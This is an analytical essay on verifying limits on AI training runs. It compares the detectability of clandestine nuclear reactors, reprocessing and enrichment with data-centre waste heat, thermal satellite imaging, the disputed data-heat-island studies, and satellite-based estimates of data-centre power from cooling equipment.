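Detection can also succeed where identification fails. A satellite can photograph a plant that separates plutonium, but the plant may look like any other factory. Dust from uranium plants is immediately identifiable by its chemistry but hard to detect from a distance, because hardly any of it reaches the air.

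Detection is also easier when the observer already suspects a particular site, because inspectors can put instruments at the fence or wipe dust from the walls instead of searching a whole country. The National Academies, in *Clandestine Stocks and Production of Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005), concluded that samples from inside a suspected plant would very probably expose any significant secret production. They had much less confidence that sampling would find plants nobody had identified.

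### Reactors

A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Plutonium forms when uranium fuel absorbs neutrons in a reactor. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites, counts 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a first bomb. Göttsche and Glaser estimate that the smallest useful reactor produces about 30 megawatts of heat and makes roughly that much plutonium in a year. Making enough for ten bombs a year would take a reactor of about 250 megawatts. The National Academies consider infrared satellites able to detect the waste heat from a reactor that size.

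Reactors also look distinctive. American satellites spotted a North Korean reactor early in its construction, and in 1986 steam from the cooling tower confirmed that it was running. Heat can't reveal a reactor before it starts, however. Israeli aircraft destroyed an apparently unfinished reactor at Al Kibar in Syria in 2007, and the IAEA did not confirm until 2011 that the building had been a reactor. Reactors also leak a little radioactive xenon and krypton, but these gases are weak evidence of a secret site because ordinary nuclear power stations leak them too.

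Hiding a reactor's heat is possible in principle. In *Potential Signatures and the Means of Detecting a Hypothetical Ground Source Cooled Nuclear Reactor*, Kim, Jungwirth and colleagues (2016) considered a reactor of tens of megawatts that draws up groundwater for cooling and pumps it back underground hot. An observer might see only wellheads instead of steam or a warm river. The study was preliminary and lists other traces such a system might leave.

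### Reprocessing

To extract the plutonium, workers chop up the used fuel and dissolve it in acid, a process called reprocessing. This frees krypton-85, a noble gas with a half-life of 10.8 years. Filters catch most other radioactive material but not krypton.

The gas matters because the plant can be hard to notice. Schoeppner describes a design that would fit inside a converted factory, with tanks from the wine, dairy or oil industry. A state could build it in four to six months and separate a bomb's worth of plutonium each week, if it accepted high radiation doses for its workers.

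In the 1950s, krypton-85 came much closer to meeting the six conditions than it does now, because the atmosphere contained little of it when British aircraft collected air samples high over the Soviet Union. Decades of reprocessing have since raised the background to about one becquerel per cubic metre, a millionfold increase according to *Tracing Noble Gas Radionuclides in the Environment*. Detectors can measure a hundredth of that or less, but the level at any one place keeps changing as plumes from known plants blow past. Within a few hundred kilometres, the plume from a small secret plant can't be distinguished from these variations.

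The test-ban network's xenon stations can be 1,000 to 2,000 kilometres apart because xenon decays quickly and its background stays low. Krypton stations would have to be about 300 kilometres apart, so covering the same area would take 11 to 44 times as many. Schoeppner considers this too expensive and proposes collecting air at random places instead.

The chance that one random sample catches a plume is the plume's detectable area divided by the area searched. For a plant that separates one bomb's worth a month, the plume covers about 23,000 square kilometres, or 0.23 percent of a country the size of China. The chance of missing it *n* times in a row is 0.9977ⁿ, which falls to 10 percent after about 1,000 samples, or 33 a day for a month. Schoeppner's own figure, for a region with moderate background variations, is about 50 a day. A plant that took a year to separate the same amount would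 need about 150 a day, because its plume is much smaller. The samples have to come from the lowest kilometre or two of the atmosphere, so in practice the country would have to allow the collection.

If all reprocessing stopped, the background would decay, and after 30 years a tenth as many samples would be enough. So the third condition depends partly on policy, because governments could make secret reprocessing easier to detect by stopping their open reprocessing.

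A known plant is far easier to monitor. Measurements around a German plant at Karlsruhe imply that a detector 700 metres away could detect the separation of 2 grams of plutonium a week. At 130 kilometres, the smallest detectable rate was 1,000 grams a week. Krypton from North Korea's plant at Yongbyon is unlikely to be detectable outside the country, but a detector in Pyongyang, about 100 kilometres away, could detect it on about 15 percent of the days when the plant emits it. Embassies are among the few places in a closed country where outsiders can run an instrument, and in the 1990s the Russian embassy in Pyongyang housed sensors supplied by the CIA, probably for this purpose.

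A violator could also freeze the krypton out of the exhaust. The most developed method captures 99 to 99.9 percent, but no plant is believed to use it routinely. A secret plant would depend on a prototype, which could break down and release a large amount at once.

Accidents sometimes reveal reprocessing. In September and October 2017, stations across Europe detected a cloud of ruthenium-106 whose composition suggested that it came from a reprocessing plant. Weather models traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia has its large Mayak complex, according to *Non-natural ruthenium isotope ratios of the undeclared 2017 atmospheric release*. Russia denied any involvement. This was probably the largest accidental release from civilian reprocessing, so a search for secret plants cannot rely on similar events.

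### Enrichment

The other route to a bomb is to raise the share of uranium-235 in natural uranium from 0.7 percent to about 90 percent, usually in fast-spinning centrifuges. The National Academies estimate that a plant making enough for ten bombs a year would need about 10,000 centrifuges, 10,000 square metres of floor and 300 kilowatts of power. A reactor making enough material for the same number of bombs gives off heat at about 800 times that power. From outside, the centrifuge plant could be mistaken for any large commercial building.

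An enrichment plant also leaks very little. *Source Terms for Routine UF6 Emissions* (Kemp, 2010) compiled measured releases from Capenhurst, a British enrichment site. The median was 0.015 grams of uranium per tonne of separative work, a measure of the effort needed to separate isotopes. Enriching enough uranium for one bomb takes roughly five tonnes of separative work, so a plant leaking at the median rate would release less than a tenth of a gram of uranium per bomb. The newest building at Capenhurst leaked at about a twentieth of that rate.

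The leaked gas reacts with moisture in the air to form uranyl fluoride, a dust that comes only from uranium processing, as Kemp explains in MIT News' *Explained* (2018). There is therefore almost no background to obscure the signal, but there is too little dust to find. A 1999 study for the IAEA, summarised by the National Academies, compared the two routes over a million square kilometres of the Middle East. A network of 26 stations would probably detect a small reprocessing plant anywhere in the area that could plausibly support one, but would detect a centrifuge plant in only a tiny fraction of the area.

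In *Initial Analysis of the Detectability of UO2F2 Aerosols*, Kemp proposed looking instead for the conversion plants that make the gas for the centrifuges. Three commercial plants released between 0.11 and 16 grams per tonne of uranium. A bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium takes about six tonnes of natural uranium, so the release would be between about 0.7 and 100 grams. But the highest figure comes from a plant that American regulators had investigated several times for excessive releases. A careful violator could install filters that remove at least 99.97 percent of fine particles, or build next to a declared plant whose emissions would mask those of the secret one.

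### Kemp's review and later work

Kemp (2016), in *Environmental Detection of Clandestine Nuclear Weapon Programs*, reviewed the field and found that nobody had deployed a robust detection system. He attributed this to high costs, the limits of detectors, simple countermeasures and uncertainty about how large the signals would be. More research could improve the prospects for detection, but Kemp concluded that long-term verification would have to rely on methods other than environmental sensing because of the potential for countermeasures.

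Later work has answered parts of this. Schoeppner's random sampling would cost less than a dense network of stations, and a violator could not time its releases to avoid it. Kemp himself suggested in 2018 that cheap solar-powered boxes could test the air for uranyl fluoride, if someone could build a sensitive enough detector. Chemists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States can now measure uranium isotopes and fluorine in a single particle simultaneously. This helps establish where a sample came from, but it does not increase the number of particles that reach the sampler.

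Göttsche and Glaser think the main weakness of older schemes is that they rely on one signal, which a violator can suppress. They favour combining data from several kinds of sensor, but still consider global networks for reprocessing and enrichment impractical, so Kemp's conclusion still holds for centrifuges. They expect combined data to be more useful to national intelligence services than to international inspectors.

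Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, think detection is still ahead of concealment but the lead may shrink. AI could quickly replace some of the expertise a secret programme needs, while detection systems have tended to improve in bursts after crises. Their model assumes starting scores of 50 for detection and 20 for concealment. Because these scores aren't measurements, the model can illustrate how concealment could overtake detection but can't predict when.

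Governments have found secret programmes by other means. The National Academies report that American intelligence learned of every known nuclear weapons programme well before it produced a bomb, through satellite photographs, intercepted messages, suspicious purchases and informers. An Iranian opposition group revealed the enrichment site at Natanz in 2002. This record makes detection look somewhat more reliable than it is, because it excludes any programme that nobody discovered. International inspectors also largely missed Iraq's programme before 1991.

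*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how test-ban verification relies mostly on sensors, whereas the search for undeclared nuclear facilities depends on tips from intelligence agencies and inspections of suspect sites.

| Condition | Nuclear test | Plutonium reactor | Reprocessing | Centrifuge plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong release | Yes | Yes, heat | Yes, krypton-85 | No |
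| Reaches outside instruments | Yes | Yes, satellites | Only within a few hundred km | Barely |
| Distinct from background | Mostly | Mostly | Poorly | Dust yes, building no |
| Gives place and time | Yes | Yes, once running | Roughly | Only from nearby |
| Threshold low enough | Down to about 500 tonnes | Yes | Only with intensive sampling | No |
| Costly to suppress | Usually | Yes | Partly | No |

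### The argument about training runs

Applied to AI, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. States can detect an activity worldwide, without the host's consent, only if it meets the six conditions.
2. Large training runs meet few of them.
3. Therefore, states cannot monitor training runs as they monitor nuclear tests.

The nuclear cases support the first premise, but several signals together may meet conditions that none of them meets alone, as a reactor's heat, steam and distinctive buildings do. Rejecting an AI signal for failing one condition would therefore be a mistake if another signal could make up for the failure.

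The second premise is factual, and the nuclear cases cannot settle it. Evidence about heat, buildings, electricity and chips has to show whether training produces a strong release that reaches outside instruments and reveals its location. Whether the background imitates the signal depends on how well observers can tell training from other computing. The last two conditions depend on how small, scattered or well hidden a run can be while remaining dangerous. Baker notes that the computing needed for high-risk AI may fall as algorithms improve, so a limit on computing would have to fall with it.

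Centrifuge plants fail most of the conditions for worldwide detection, but states have still agreed to limits on enrichment and checked them through declarations, intelligence and inspections. If training runs resemble centrifuge plants, verifying limits on them would need similar cooperation.

### Whether imperfect detection is enough

A government may decide not to cheat even if it would probably get away with it. Suppose undetected cheating brings a gain *G*, getting caught brings a loss *L*, and the chance of getting caught is *p*. Cheating is worthwhile only if (1 − *p*)*G* is greater than *pL*, so deterrence requires *p* to be at least *G*/(*G* + *L*). If the loss is nine times the gain, a 10 percent chance of detection is enough.

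Long activities also give observers more chances to detect them. If a detector in Pyongyang registers krypton on 15 percent of emission days, and the days are independent, the chance of at least one detection in 30 such days is 1 − 0.85³⁰, or more than 99 percent. A training run that lasts for months might likewise be detected on any of many days, whereas a bomb explodes only once. On this view, outside monitoring would deter violations even if training fell well short of the six conditions.

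But the days may not be independent, because a filter or an underground hall that hides a site on one day usually hides it on later days too. Watching for longer may therefore add little. Baker also argues that weak verification makes each state more inclined to cheat before the others do, and expects states to recognise the weakness because experts examine important verification systems closely.

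A faint signal must also lead to consequences. PNNL's *Onsite Aerosol Collection and Analysis for Uranium Enrichment Safeguards* calls sampling an effective deterrent in centrifuge plants, even though laboratory results often take months. Those samples, however, come from inside the plants. The National Academies expect that if a country refused to admit inspectors to a suspected secret site, other countries would treat the refusal as an admission of guilt. The pressure to admit them is much stronger if a treaty gives inspectors a right to enter.

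The size of the gain also matters. A government might believe that a secret training run would give it a decisive lead over its rivals. If it values that lead at nine times the penalty for getting caught, cheating is worth the risk unless the chance of detection is at least 90 percent.

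## Heat: as much energy as a bomb, released over months

A data centre turns almost all the electricity it uses into heat. Its chips store hardly any energy, so whatever the grid delivers soon leaves the building as warm air, warm water or vapour. A one-gigawatt site releases as much energy as a one-kiloton bomb (4.184 trillion joules) about every 70 minutes. In a day it releases about 21 kilotons, more than the Hiroshima bomb.

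Smaller sites reach similar totals over a whole training run. A site that draws 100 megawatts for 90 days uses 100 × 24 × 90 = 216,000 megawatt-hours, or 216 gigawatt-hours. At 1.16 gigawatt-hours per kiloton, that is about 186 kilotons, more than the roughly 160 kilotons estimated for North Korea's largest test. Seismometers around the world detected that test but would not detect the data centre, because it releases its energy gradually as heat.

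### Why the heat makes no wave

A bomb releases its energy much faster than a data centre does. If a one-kiloton bomb releases its energy in a millionth of a second, its average power is about 4 × 10¹⁸ watts, four billion times that of a gigawatt data centre. A strong pressure wave forms when something heats up faster than it can expand. This happens around a buried bomb, but air passing over a data centre's cooling equipment has time to expand. If the air warms by 10 degrees, it becomes about 3 percent lighter and rises, and its pressure hardly changes. The ground doesn't carry the heat away either, because heat spreads only a few metres through soil in a year.

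The wind then mixes the warm air with the air around it. A simple formula gives the warming that remains:

warming = P / (1,200 × v × A)

Here P is the heat output in watts, v is the wind speed in metres per second, and A is the cross-section of the plume in square metres. The 1,200 is the number of joules needed to warm a cubic metre of air by one degree. In a wind of 5 metres per second, a gigawatt plume that has spread to 1.7 kilometres wide and 1 kilometre deep is only 0.1°C warmer than its surroundings. At ten times that width, the difference is 0.01°C. Air temperature commonly changes by several degrees between day and night, so a thermometer across the border couldn't detect the plume.

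Monitoring stations can detect radioxenon after similar dilution because each decay identifies the atom, but warm air carries no such label.

Thermometers can detect the heat close to a site. Arizona State University's *Turning down the heat from data centers* (2026) describes the first direct measurements of air temperature upwind and downwind of data centres. The study covered four mainly air-cooled sites near Phoenix with capacities of 36 to 169 megawatts, according to Wiss' *Data Centers Are Raising Neighborhood Temperatures, New Research Shows* (2026). Facilities Dive reports that the exhaust was 8 to 14°C hotter than the air next to the cooling equipment, and that neighbourhoods about 500 metres away were 0.7 to 2.2°C warmer. Downwind air was on average 0.7 to 0.9°C warmer than upwind air, according to Question of Cities' *Data Center Waste Heat as an Emerging Urban Thermal Hazard*.

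These measurements are about what the formula predicts. A 100-megawatt plume 200 metres wide and 100 metres deep, in a breeze of 3 metres per second, would be 1.4°C warmer than its surroundings. But a thermometer 500 metres from a data centre is nearly always inside the country being monitored, so it doesn't help with remote sensing.

### How thinly the heat spreads over the ground

Heat per unit area of ground is a second measure of dilution, and it can be compared with sunlight. The midday sun in a clear sky delivers about 1,000 watts per square metre, and the average over day, night and the seasons is roughly 200 in many inhabited places. The table gives the heat in watts per square metre, assuming all of it spreads evenly over the area.

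| Area | 1 gigawatt | 100 megawatts | 15 megawatts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site of 4 square kilometres | 250 | 25 | 3.8 |
| Circle of 1.6 km radius | 124 | 12 | 1.9 |
| Circle of 4.5 km radius | 16 | 1.6 | 0.24 |
| Circle of 10 km radius | 3.2 | 0.32 | 0.05 |

A gigawatt site gives off somewhat more heat than it receives from the sun on average. Spread over a circle with a 10-kilometre radius, that heat is less than 2 percent of the average sunlight falling there. Switching crops can change a field's heat balance by more than that, because pale plants reflect more sunlight than dark ones.

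### What a thermal satellite measures

Infrared light can carry the heat signal out of the country. Every surface emits it, and the amount rises with the fourth power of the surface's temperature measured from absolute zero. At 27°C, a perfect emitter radiates about 460 watts per square metre, and each further degree adds about 6. A thermal satellite records part of this radiation, mostly at wavelengths where clear air is nearly transparent, and a computer calculates the surface's temperature from it.

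Real surfaces radiate only a fraction of what a perfect emitter would, and this fraction is called emissivity. NASA's *Introduction to Thermal Remote Sensing and Applications in Urban Heat Island Mapping* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that a 1.5 percent error in emissivity shifts the calculated temperature by about one degree. On the lava of Mauna Loa in Hawaii, two ways of processing the same satellite data gave temperatures 14 degrees apart. NASA also warns that its better method may be inaccurate for some metals, and roofs and cooling equipment contain a lot of metal. An observer can avoid most of this error by comparing the same roof on different dates, since its emissivity changes little.

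Thermal radiation is weak, so the sensors need large detector elements and usually cooling, which makes small pixels expensive. NASA gives these figures for publicly available data:

| Instrument | Pixel size | Time between images |
|---|---|---|
| MODIS | 1 kilometre | 1 day |
| Landsat 8 and 9 | 100 metres | 16 days for each satellite |
| ECOSTRESS, on the International Space Station | 38 × 69 metres | 3 to 5 days |
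| Next generation of agency missions | 50 to 60 metres | 1 to 3 days |

ECOSTRESS covers only latitudes between 52° north and 52° south, which leaves out Scandinavia and most of Russia.

A pixel shows the average temperature of the area it covers. If 1,000 square metres of cooling equipment is 15 degrees hotter than its surroundings, it raises the temperature of a Landsat pixel by about 1.5 degrees, but that of a MODIS pixel by only 0.015. Measurement errors are around one degree, so the equipment would be near the detection limit for Landsat and far below it for MODIS. Landsat has a better chance of detecting the largest sites, which have much more equipment, spread over many pixels.

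Clouds block thermal infrared, so when one covers a pixel, the sensor measures something cooler than the ground, as *Urban Heat MiniCubes* (2026) points out. *End-to-End Landsat Land Surface Temperature Reconstruction with AlphaEarth Embeddings* (2026) used the daytime Landsat images of the New York area from 2022. Eight of the 60 images showed less than a tenth of the ground. The other 52 average one a week, and some were partly cloudy. Any one building appears in fewer images, because the area spans two of Landsat's tracks. A 90-day training run there would offer at most a dozen or so usable daytime images. That could still be enough, because the site stays hot throughout the run.

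Sunlight also makes this heat harder to detect by day. Satellites measure the temperature of surfaces, not of the air above them, and NASA gives the example of a dark roof at 60°C when the air is 35°C. On such a day, exhaust like that measured in Arizona would be about 43 to 49°C, so the equipment releasing it could look cooler than the roof. After dark the roof cools and the equipment stands out. ECOSTRESS passes over at varying hours, so it takes some images at night. *Land Cover Types Drive the Surface Temperature* (Defourny, 2025) calls for better night-time measurements, which planned satellites should provide.

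Even a perfect thermal image captures only a small part of the heat. If a gigawatt site had 100,000 square metres of cooling equipment 15 degrees hotter than its surroundings, the extra infrared radiation would be about 9 megawatts, or 1 percent of the site's heat. The rest would leave in the warm air, which is almost invisible to the sensor. So a thermal image can indicate that a site is working but is a poor measure of its power. Analysts estimate power from the number and size of the site's cooling units.

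### A cryptocurrency mine in Texas

SatVu, a British company that sells thermal images, has photographed a cryptocurrency mine at Rockdale, Texas, at a resolution of 3.5 metres, much finer than public satellites can manage. The company did not name the mine. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* notes that Riot Platforms owns a 700-megawatt mine at Rockdale, and that the satellite probably took the picture in 2023.

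At this resolution, the image distinguishes the temperatures of individual pieces of equipment. Working rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards appeared warm, so SatVu could tell which parts of the site were active. However, a warm chiller may be running below capacity, and a warm transformer shows only that current is flowing through it. The image doesn't show what the machines were computing, and an AI site with similar cooling could look much the same.

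SatVu claims in *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) that such images can reveal when a new data centre starts operating, often days or weeks before the owner announces it. This is plausible, since a site's chillers and transformers have to start working when its computers do. But it is a sales claim, supported by the Rockdale picture rather than a list of dated predictions. SatVu also promises round-the-clock monitoring regardless of weather, which is impossible for a thermal camera in orbit because clouds block its view.

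The satellite, HotSat-1, failed in December 2023, and the company had not launched a replacement when it released the picture two years later. Each image covers 16 square kilometres. Photographing a country the size of China once would take about 600,000 images, so this kind of satellite is suited to watching known or suspected sites rather than searching for new ones. Landsat can search much larger areas, but each of its pixels covers as much ground as about 800 of HotSat-1's.

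### The claim that data centres warm the land for miles around

Data centres would be much easier to find if they warmed the land around them. A warm patch 20 kilometres across would fill about 300 MODIS pixels, and analysts could look for such patches in free daily images of the whole world. Marinoni, Lio' and colleagues (2026) reported warming on that scale in *The data heat island effect*.

They combined MODIS surface temperatures from 2004 to 2024, on a grid of 500-metre squares, with a database of more than 11,000 data centres. To reduce the influence of other human activity, they kept the 8,472 sites outside dense urban areas. After they removed faulty records and outliers, 6,733 data points remained. For each one they calculated how much warmer the site was in the month it opened than in the months before:

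warming = T₀ − (T₋₁ + T₋₂ + … + T₋ₖ) / k

T₀ is the average temperature in the opening month, T₋₁ is the average one month earlier, and k is the number of earlier months in the comparison. With five years of earlier data, the average warming was 2.07°C, and warming at individual sites ranged from 0.3 to 9.1°C. Warming of at least 1°C extended 4.5 kilometres from the data centres. The warming fell to 30 percent of its full strength within 7 kilometres, and Marinoni and colleagues could detect it up to 10 kilometres away. They estimated that it could affect up to 343 million people.

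CP24's *scientists have found an alarming environmental impact of vast data centres* (2026) reported that the researchers had filtered out the seasons, global warming and other influences. A slow warming trend is an unlikely explanation for their result, which was 2.03°C with one year of earlier data and 2.12°C with ten. But they did not compare the data centres with other new buildings, such as warehouses, so they can't separate the effect of running computers from the effect of replacing a field with roofs and car parks.

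The blogger Andy Masley argues that the buildings explain nearly all of the warming. He assumes that roofs and paving are 20°C hotter than grass in the sun. Covering a tenth of a 500-metre square with them would then raise its average temperature by 2°C. A modest data centre and its car park would cover that much, 25,000 square metres. He suggests that other construction explains the more distant warming. Marinoni and colleagues cite the Bajío region of Mexico as an example of data centres warming the land, but between 2004 and 2019 Bajío also received $37.6 billion of foreign investment, nearly two-thirds of it in manufacturing.

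Masley's 20 degrees is a rough assumption, but Defourny found a similar gap of about 16 degrees in daytime images, with built-up surfaces 8.9°C hotter than the city average and broadleaf trees 7.4°C cooler. A 16-degree gap raises the necessary area to about 32,000 square metres, which is still small for a data centre. The true area could be larger still, because the gap between buildings and grass is probably smaller than the gap between buildings and trees, and both shrink at night.

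The dilution figures make waste heat an unlikely cause of the warming. According to Masley, an outdoor surface loses at least 10 to 15 watts more per square metre for each degree it warms. Keeping the land 1°C warmer out to 4.5 kilometres would take at least 10 watts per square metre over 64 square kilometres, or about 640 megawatts, even if all the heat went into the ground. Judge (2026), in *Data centers face new scrutiny over heat island effect*, writes that most sites in the database were around 10 to 20 megawatts, which is 30 to 60 times too little. Most of their heat also rises and blows away, and Masley estimates that only 2 to 5 percent reaches the ground within 1.6 kilometres. Even a 100-megawatt site would then warm that ground by only 0.02 to 0.05°C, compared with the roughly 1.5°C that Marinoni and colleagues found there.

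Today's largest sites are much bigger than those in the database. By the same estimate, a gigawatt site would warm the ground within 1.6 kilometres by about 0.2 to 0.5°C. That is within the error of a single image, but averaging many images might make the warming detectable.

The temperature jumps in the month of opening and then stays level, which remains unexplained. Construction takes many months, so its effect should appear earlier and more gradually. With only one year of earlier data, much of the comparison period would fall during construction, so the measured warming should be smaller, but it isn't. Masley first suggested that builders add roofs and car parks at the very end, then withdrew the point about roofs after readers who knew more about construction told him they were probably not the cause. He calls the jump a mystery and wonders whether the opening dates in the database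 are accurate, but random errors in the dates would blur a sudden jump rather than create one.

Waste heat doesn't explain the jump either. Masley and Judge both point out that operators usually fill a data centre with computers over months or years, so the warming should keep growing after it opens. The data may be wrong. Masley reports that the article Marinoni and colleagues cite for their temperature grid describes a European product with 250-metre squares, not a worldwide one with 500-metre squares.

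A later study with comparison sites found no such warming. Jiawei Jing of the Makuhari Development Corporation led the work, which Harper (2026) summarises in *New Study Challenges Data Heat Island Claims Around Hyperscale Data Centres*. Jing's team used 13 years of thermal satellite images to study 12 data centres near Tokyo, built between 2011 and 2025. At night, when server heat should be easiest to see, the temperature directly over the sites hardly changed, and warming around whole clusters of data centres stayed below 0.3°C. The team calculated that warming as large and widespread as Marinoni and colleagues reported would need 6 to 43 times as much heat as the sites can release. This broadly agrees with the estimate from Masley's figures.

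During the day, the new data centres made the ground 1.8 to 2.2°C cooler, because their roofs reflect more sunlight than the fields they replaced. This contradicts Masley's assumption that a new building always looks hotter than grass, but it supports his larger point that construction can change the surface temperature by about two degrees without any heat from the computers. In tests in dry and continental climates, night-time warming appeared during construction, before anyone had installed servers. Twelve sites in one part of Japan are a small sample, but the comparison with similar land makes this the stronger evidence about the cause.

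Marinoni and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply to the criticism. The public argument continues, partly because people confuse land temperature with air temperature. In August 2026, CBS News' *Is a massive data center hub heating up a town outside London?* reported researchers' view that people in Slough were probably feeling the heat of the town's data centres. The Arizona measurements make this believable for streets a few hundred metres downwind, but they don't support a warm zone that reaches 10 kilometres in every direction.

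### Heat and the six conditions

Heat fully meets the first condition, a strong release that the activity can't avoid. A violator can only move the heat elsewhere. Cooling a 100-megawatt site with river water, for example, would take about 5 cubic metres of water per second if the water warmed by 5 degrees, and the warm water would show up in thermal images where it flowed back into the river. The groundwater cooling that Kim and colleagues considered for a hidden reactor would be harder to detect, but it would have to work on a much larger scale than the tens of megawatts they studied.

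Outside instruments can detect the heat only from above. A seismic station registers explosions without anyone having to choose a target, but detecting heat requires a satellite over the right place under a clear sky, preferably at night. An analyst then has to recognise a few warm pixels among many others, including those from factories, power stations and sunlit roofs. Once the analyst has found the site, its position is known precisely, but the run's starting date is known only to within the gap between clear images. A gap of a week or two matters little for a run that lasts months.

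The National Academies judged that infrared satellites can detect a 250-megawatt reactor. A 250-megawatt data centre gives off as much heat, and the largest sites give off several times more, so satellites may be able to detect data centres too. But a data centre can spread its heat over hundreds of fans, while a reactor may release it through one cooling tower or outflow, which makes a hot spot. A data centre might therefore have to give off more heat than a reactor for a satellite to detect it.

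Thermal images are more useful at a site that observers already know about. If a state agreed to shut down a large data centre, other states could check its chillers and transformers on several clear nights. The owner could fake activity by running the cooling equipment and some heaters, but hiding real activity would be much harder because the site would still have to release hundreds of megawatts of heat.

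## Buildings and cooling equipment seen from orbit

The equipment that carries heat out of a data centre is easier to measure from orbit than the heat itself. Cooling towers and fans stay in place for years, and an ordinary photograph taken on any clear day can show them. Epoch AI bases many of its figures for the world's largest sites on fan counts from such photographs. The method allows a small research group like Epoch to estimate the power of a Chinese site without anyone's permission, but Epoch has mostly applied it to sites that others had already found.

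### Recognising a data centre

From above, data halls and warehouses both look like large buildings with flat, usually pale roofs. Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses the combination of cooling units, backup generators and a substation to distinguish modern AI data centres from warehouses and factories. AI chips give off so much heat that most of the cooling equipment has to stand outdoors, on the roof or along the walls. The generators, usually diesel, keep the site running if its main power fails. The substation lowers the grid's high voltage to a level the site can use. A big building with only trucks and loading bays around its edges is probably a warehouse, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

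The table gives the pixel size an analyst needs for each feature, meaning the width of the square of ground that one pixel covers.

| Feature | Appearance from above | Pixel size needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared land, new roofs | Bare soil, later a large pale rectangle | 10 metres |
| Substation | Grey lot with steel frames and transformers | 50 centimetres |
| Backup generators | Thin rectangles in a row, without fans | 50 centimetres |
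| Cooling towers | Blocks with a few very large fans | 50 centimetres |
| Air-cooled chillers | Boxes with many small fans | 30 centimetres or finer |

A cooling tower gets rid of heat by evaporating some of its water. An air-cooled chiller uses a refrigerant and blows the heat into the air.

The European satellite Sentinel-2 frequently provides free images with 10-metre pixels. A new building of 100,000 square metres is easy to notice because it fills about 1,000 pixels, but a cooling fan 5.5 metres wide covers only about half the width of one. Commercial satellites take images with 30-centimetre pixels, in which the same fan is about 18 pixels across. These images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre.

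The features vary from place to place. Substations in China and the United Arab Emirates are often indoors. Water-cooled chillers are usually indoors too, and a site's power plant may be too far away to appear in the same image. The Federation of American Scientists therefore offers its descriptions only as guidelines.

### From fans to chips

The researchers start with cooling because it is a good guide to power, and power leads to estimates of both computing capacity and cost, as Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI explained in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. They identify the type of cooling unit, count the units and their fans, and measure the fans or the floor space of each unit. Manufacturers publish these dimensions together with the heat each product can remove. From the specifications of hundreds of products, Epoch AI worked out how cooling capacity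 depends on features that a satellite can photograph. Two formulas then convert the capacity into power:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

total power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the cooling units remove along with the heat from the computers. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the power used by the whole site divided by the power used by its computing hardware. The default PUE is 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else.

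One building at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres wide. The model gives them a total capacity of 210.5 megawatts, or about 15 megawatts per fan. A permit document for the site puts the towers' capacity at 144,480 gallons of water a minute. By an industry convention, three gallons a minute count as one cooling-tower ton, which is 4,396 watts:

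144,480 / 3 × 4,396 watts ≈ 211.7 megawatts

The two figures differ by about half a percent. But the permit confirms only how much heat the towers can remove. With an overhead of at most 1.2, the formula alone would give the building at least 175 megawatts of IT power, more than twice the 79 megawatts that Epoch AI's own database lists for each finished building in *Google Omaha*. Google may have installed a lot of spare cooling.

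Two more formulas lead from power to computing:

number of chips = IT power / (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

H100-equivalents = number of chips × FLOP/s per chip / (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

The server overhead covers the ordinary processors, memory and networking that share a server with the AI chips. The IT overhead covers computing hardware outside those servers. For chips not made by Nvidia, Epoch AI combines the two into one factor of 1.74. A chip rated at 1,000 watts would need 1,740 watts of IT power, and a 100-megawatt hall could hold about 57,000 of them. The number in the second formula is the top speed of an H100 with 8-bit numbers, the format that most leading training runs now use, as far as the researchers know. It is about twice the chip's speed with more precise 16-bit numbers.

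Photographs don't show which chips a building contains. If the owner hasn't disclosed them, the researchers assume they are the chips the owner was buying about three months before the building opened. At Omaha, this assumption affects the estimate of computing capacity more than any likely error in counting fans. All three finished buildings have the same estimated power, but the first added about 40,000 H100-equivalents to the site's total, the second 48,000 and the third 111,000, because Google had better chips when the later buildings opened.

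### How large the errors are

According to manufacturers' specifications, a cooling unit's real capacity can be anywhere from half to twice the model's estimate, depending on how the owner runs it. The errors found so far are smaller. In the two cases where the researchers obtained the true cooling capacity, their estimates were almost exactly right. In other cases, the model's estimate was between 77 and 118 percent of a figure based on different evidence, such as the number of chips.

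These comparisons make the model look more accurate than it is, because its developers had adjusted it to fit the reference data after finding larger errors. Their error margin of a factor of 1.4, which covers four in five of their IT power estimates, is a safer guide. With that margin, an estimate of 500 megawatts means a range of about 360 to 700.

Mistaking one kind of equipment for another can cause a much bigger error. The researchers first mistook the cooling units at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for evaporative towers, so the model gave an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts. They recognised that this was unrealistic for a building of that size, though they might not have questioned a less extreme estimate. They later learned that the units were air-cooled condensers.

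The model doesn't work for Amazon's standard data centre design, which has no obvious fans outside. One of these data centres can house tens of thousands of Trainium chips, Amazon's own AI processors. Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical as companies pack more computing power into the same space. Until then, cooling equipment is not a reliable way to tell whether a building contains AI chips.

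Other evidence can make up for some of these weaknesses. The researchers had six estimates of total power for each building at Stargate Abilene in Texas, some from direct reports and others based on the cooling equipment or the chips. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and the researchers settled on 147. In the United States, data centres normally need air-quality permits for their diesel generators, and the permit files often list the number of generators and the power of each. Owners often install enough generators to run the whole site, although this is becoming less common at the largest sites. An analyst studying a country that publishes no such permits has fewer ways to catch a mistake.

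### How the sites were found

Photographs have helped much more with measuring data centres than with finding them. Epoch AI usually learns of a site from a company announcement, a news report, someone else's database or a social media post. It first learned of Amazon's data centres in Mississippi, for example, from *The New York Times*. Once the researchers had read that some were in Madison County, they searched satellite images of the county and noticed a large area of freshly cleared land. They recognised the buildings there by their resemblance to an Amazon data centre in Indiana. When images don't reveal the exact location, a permit or another document often does.

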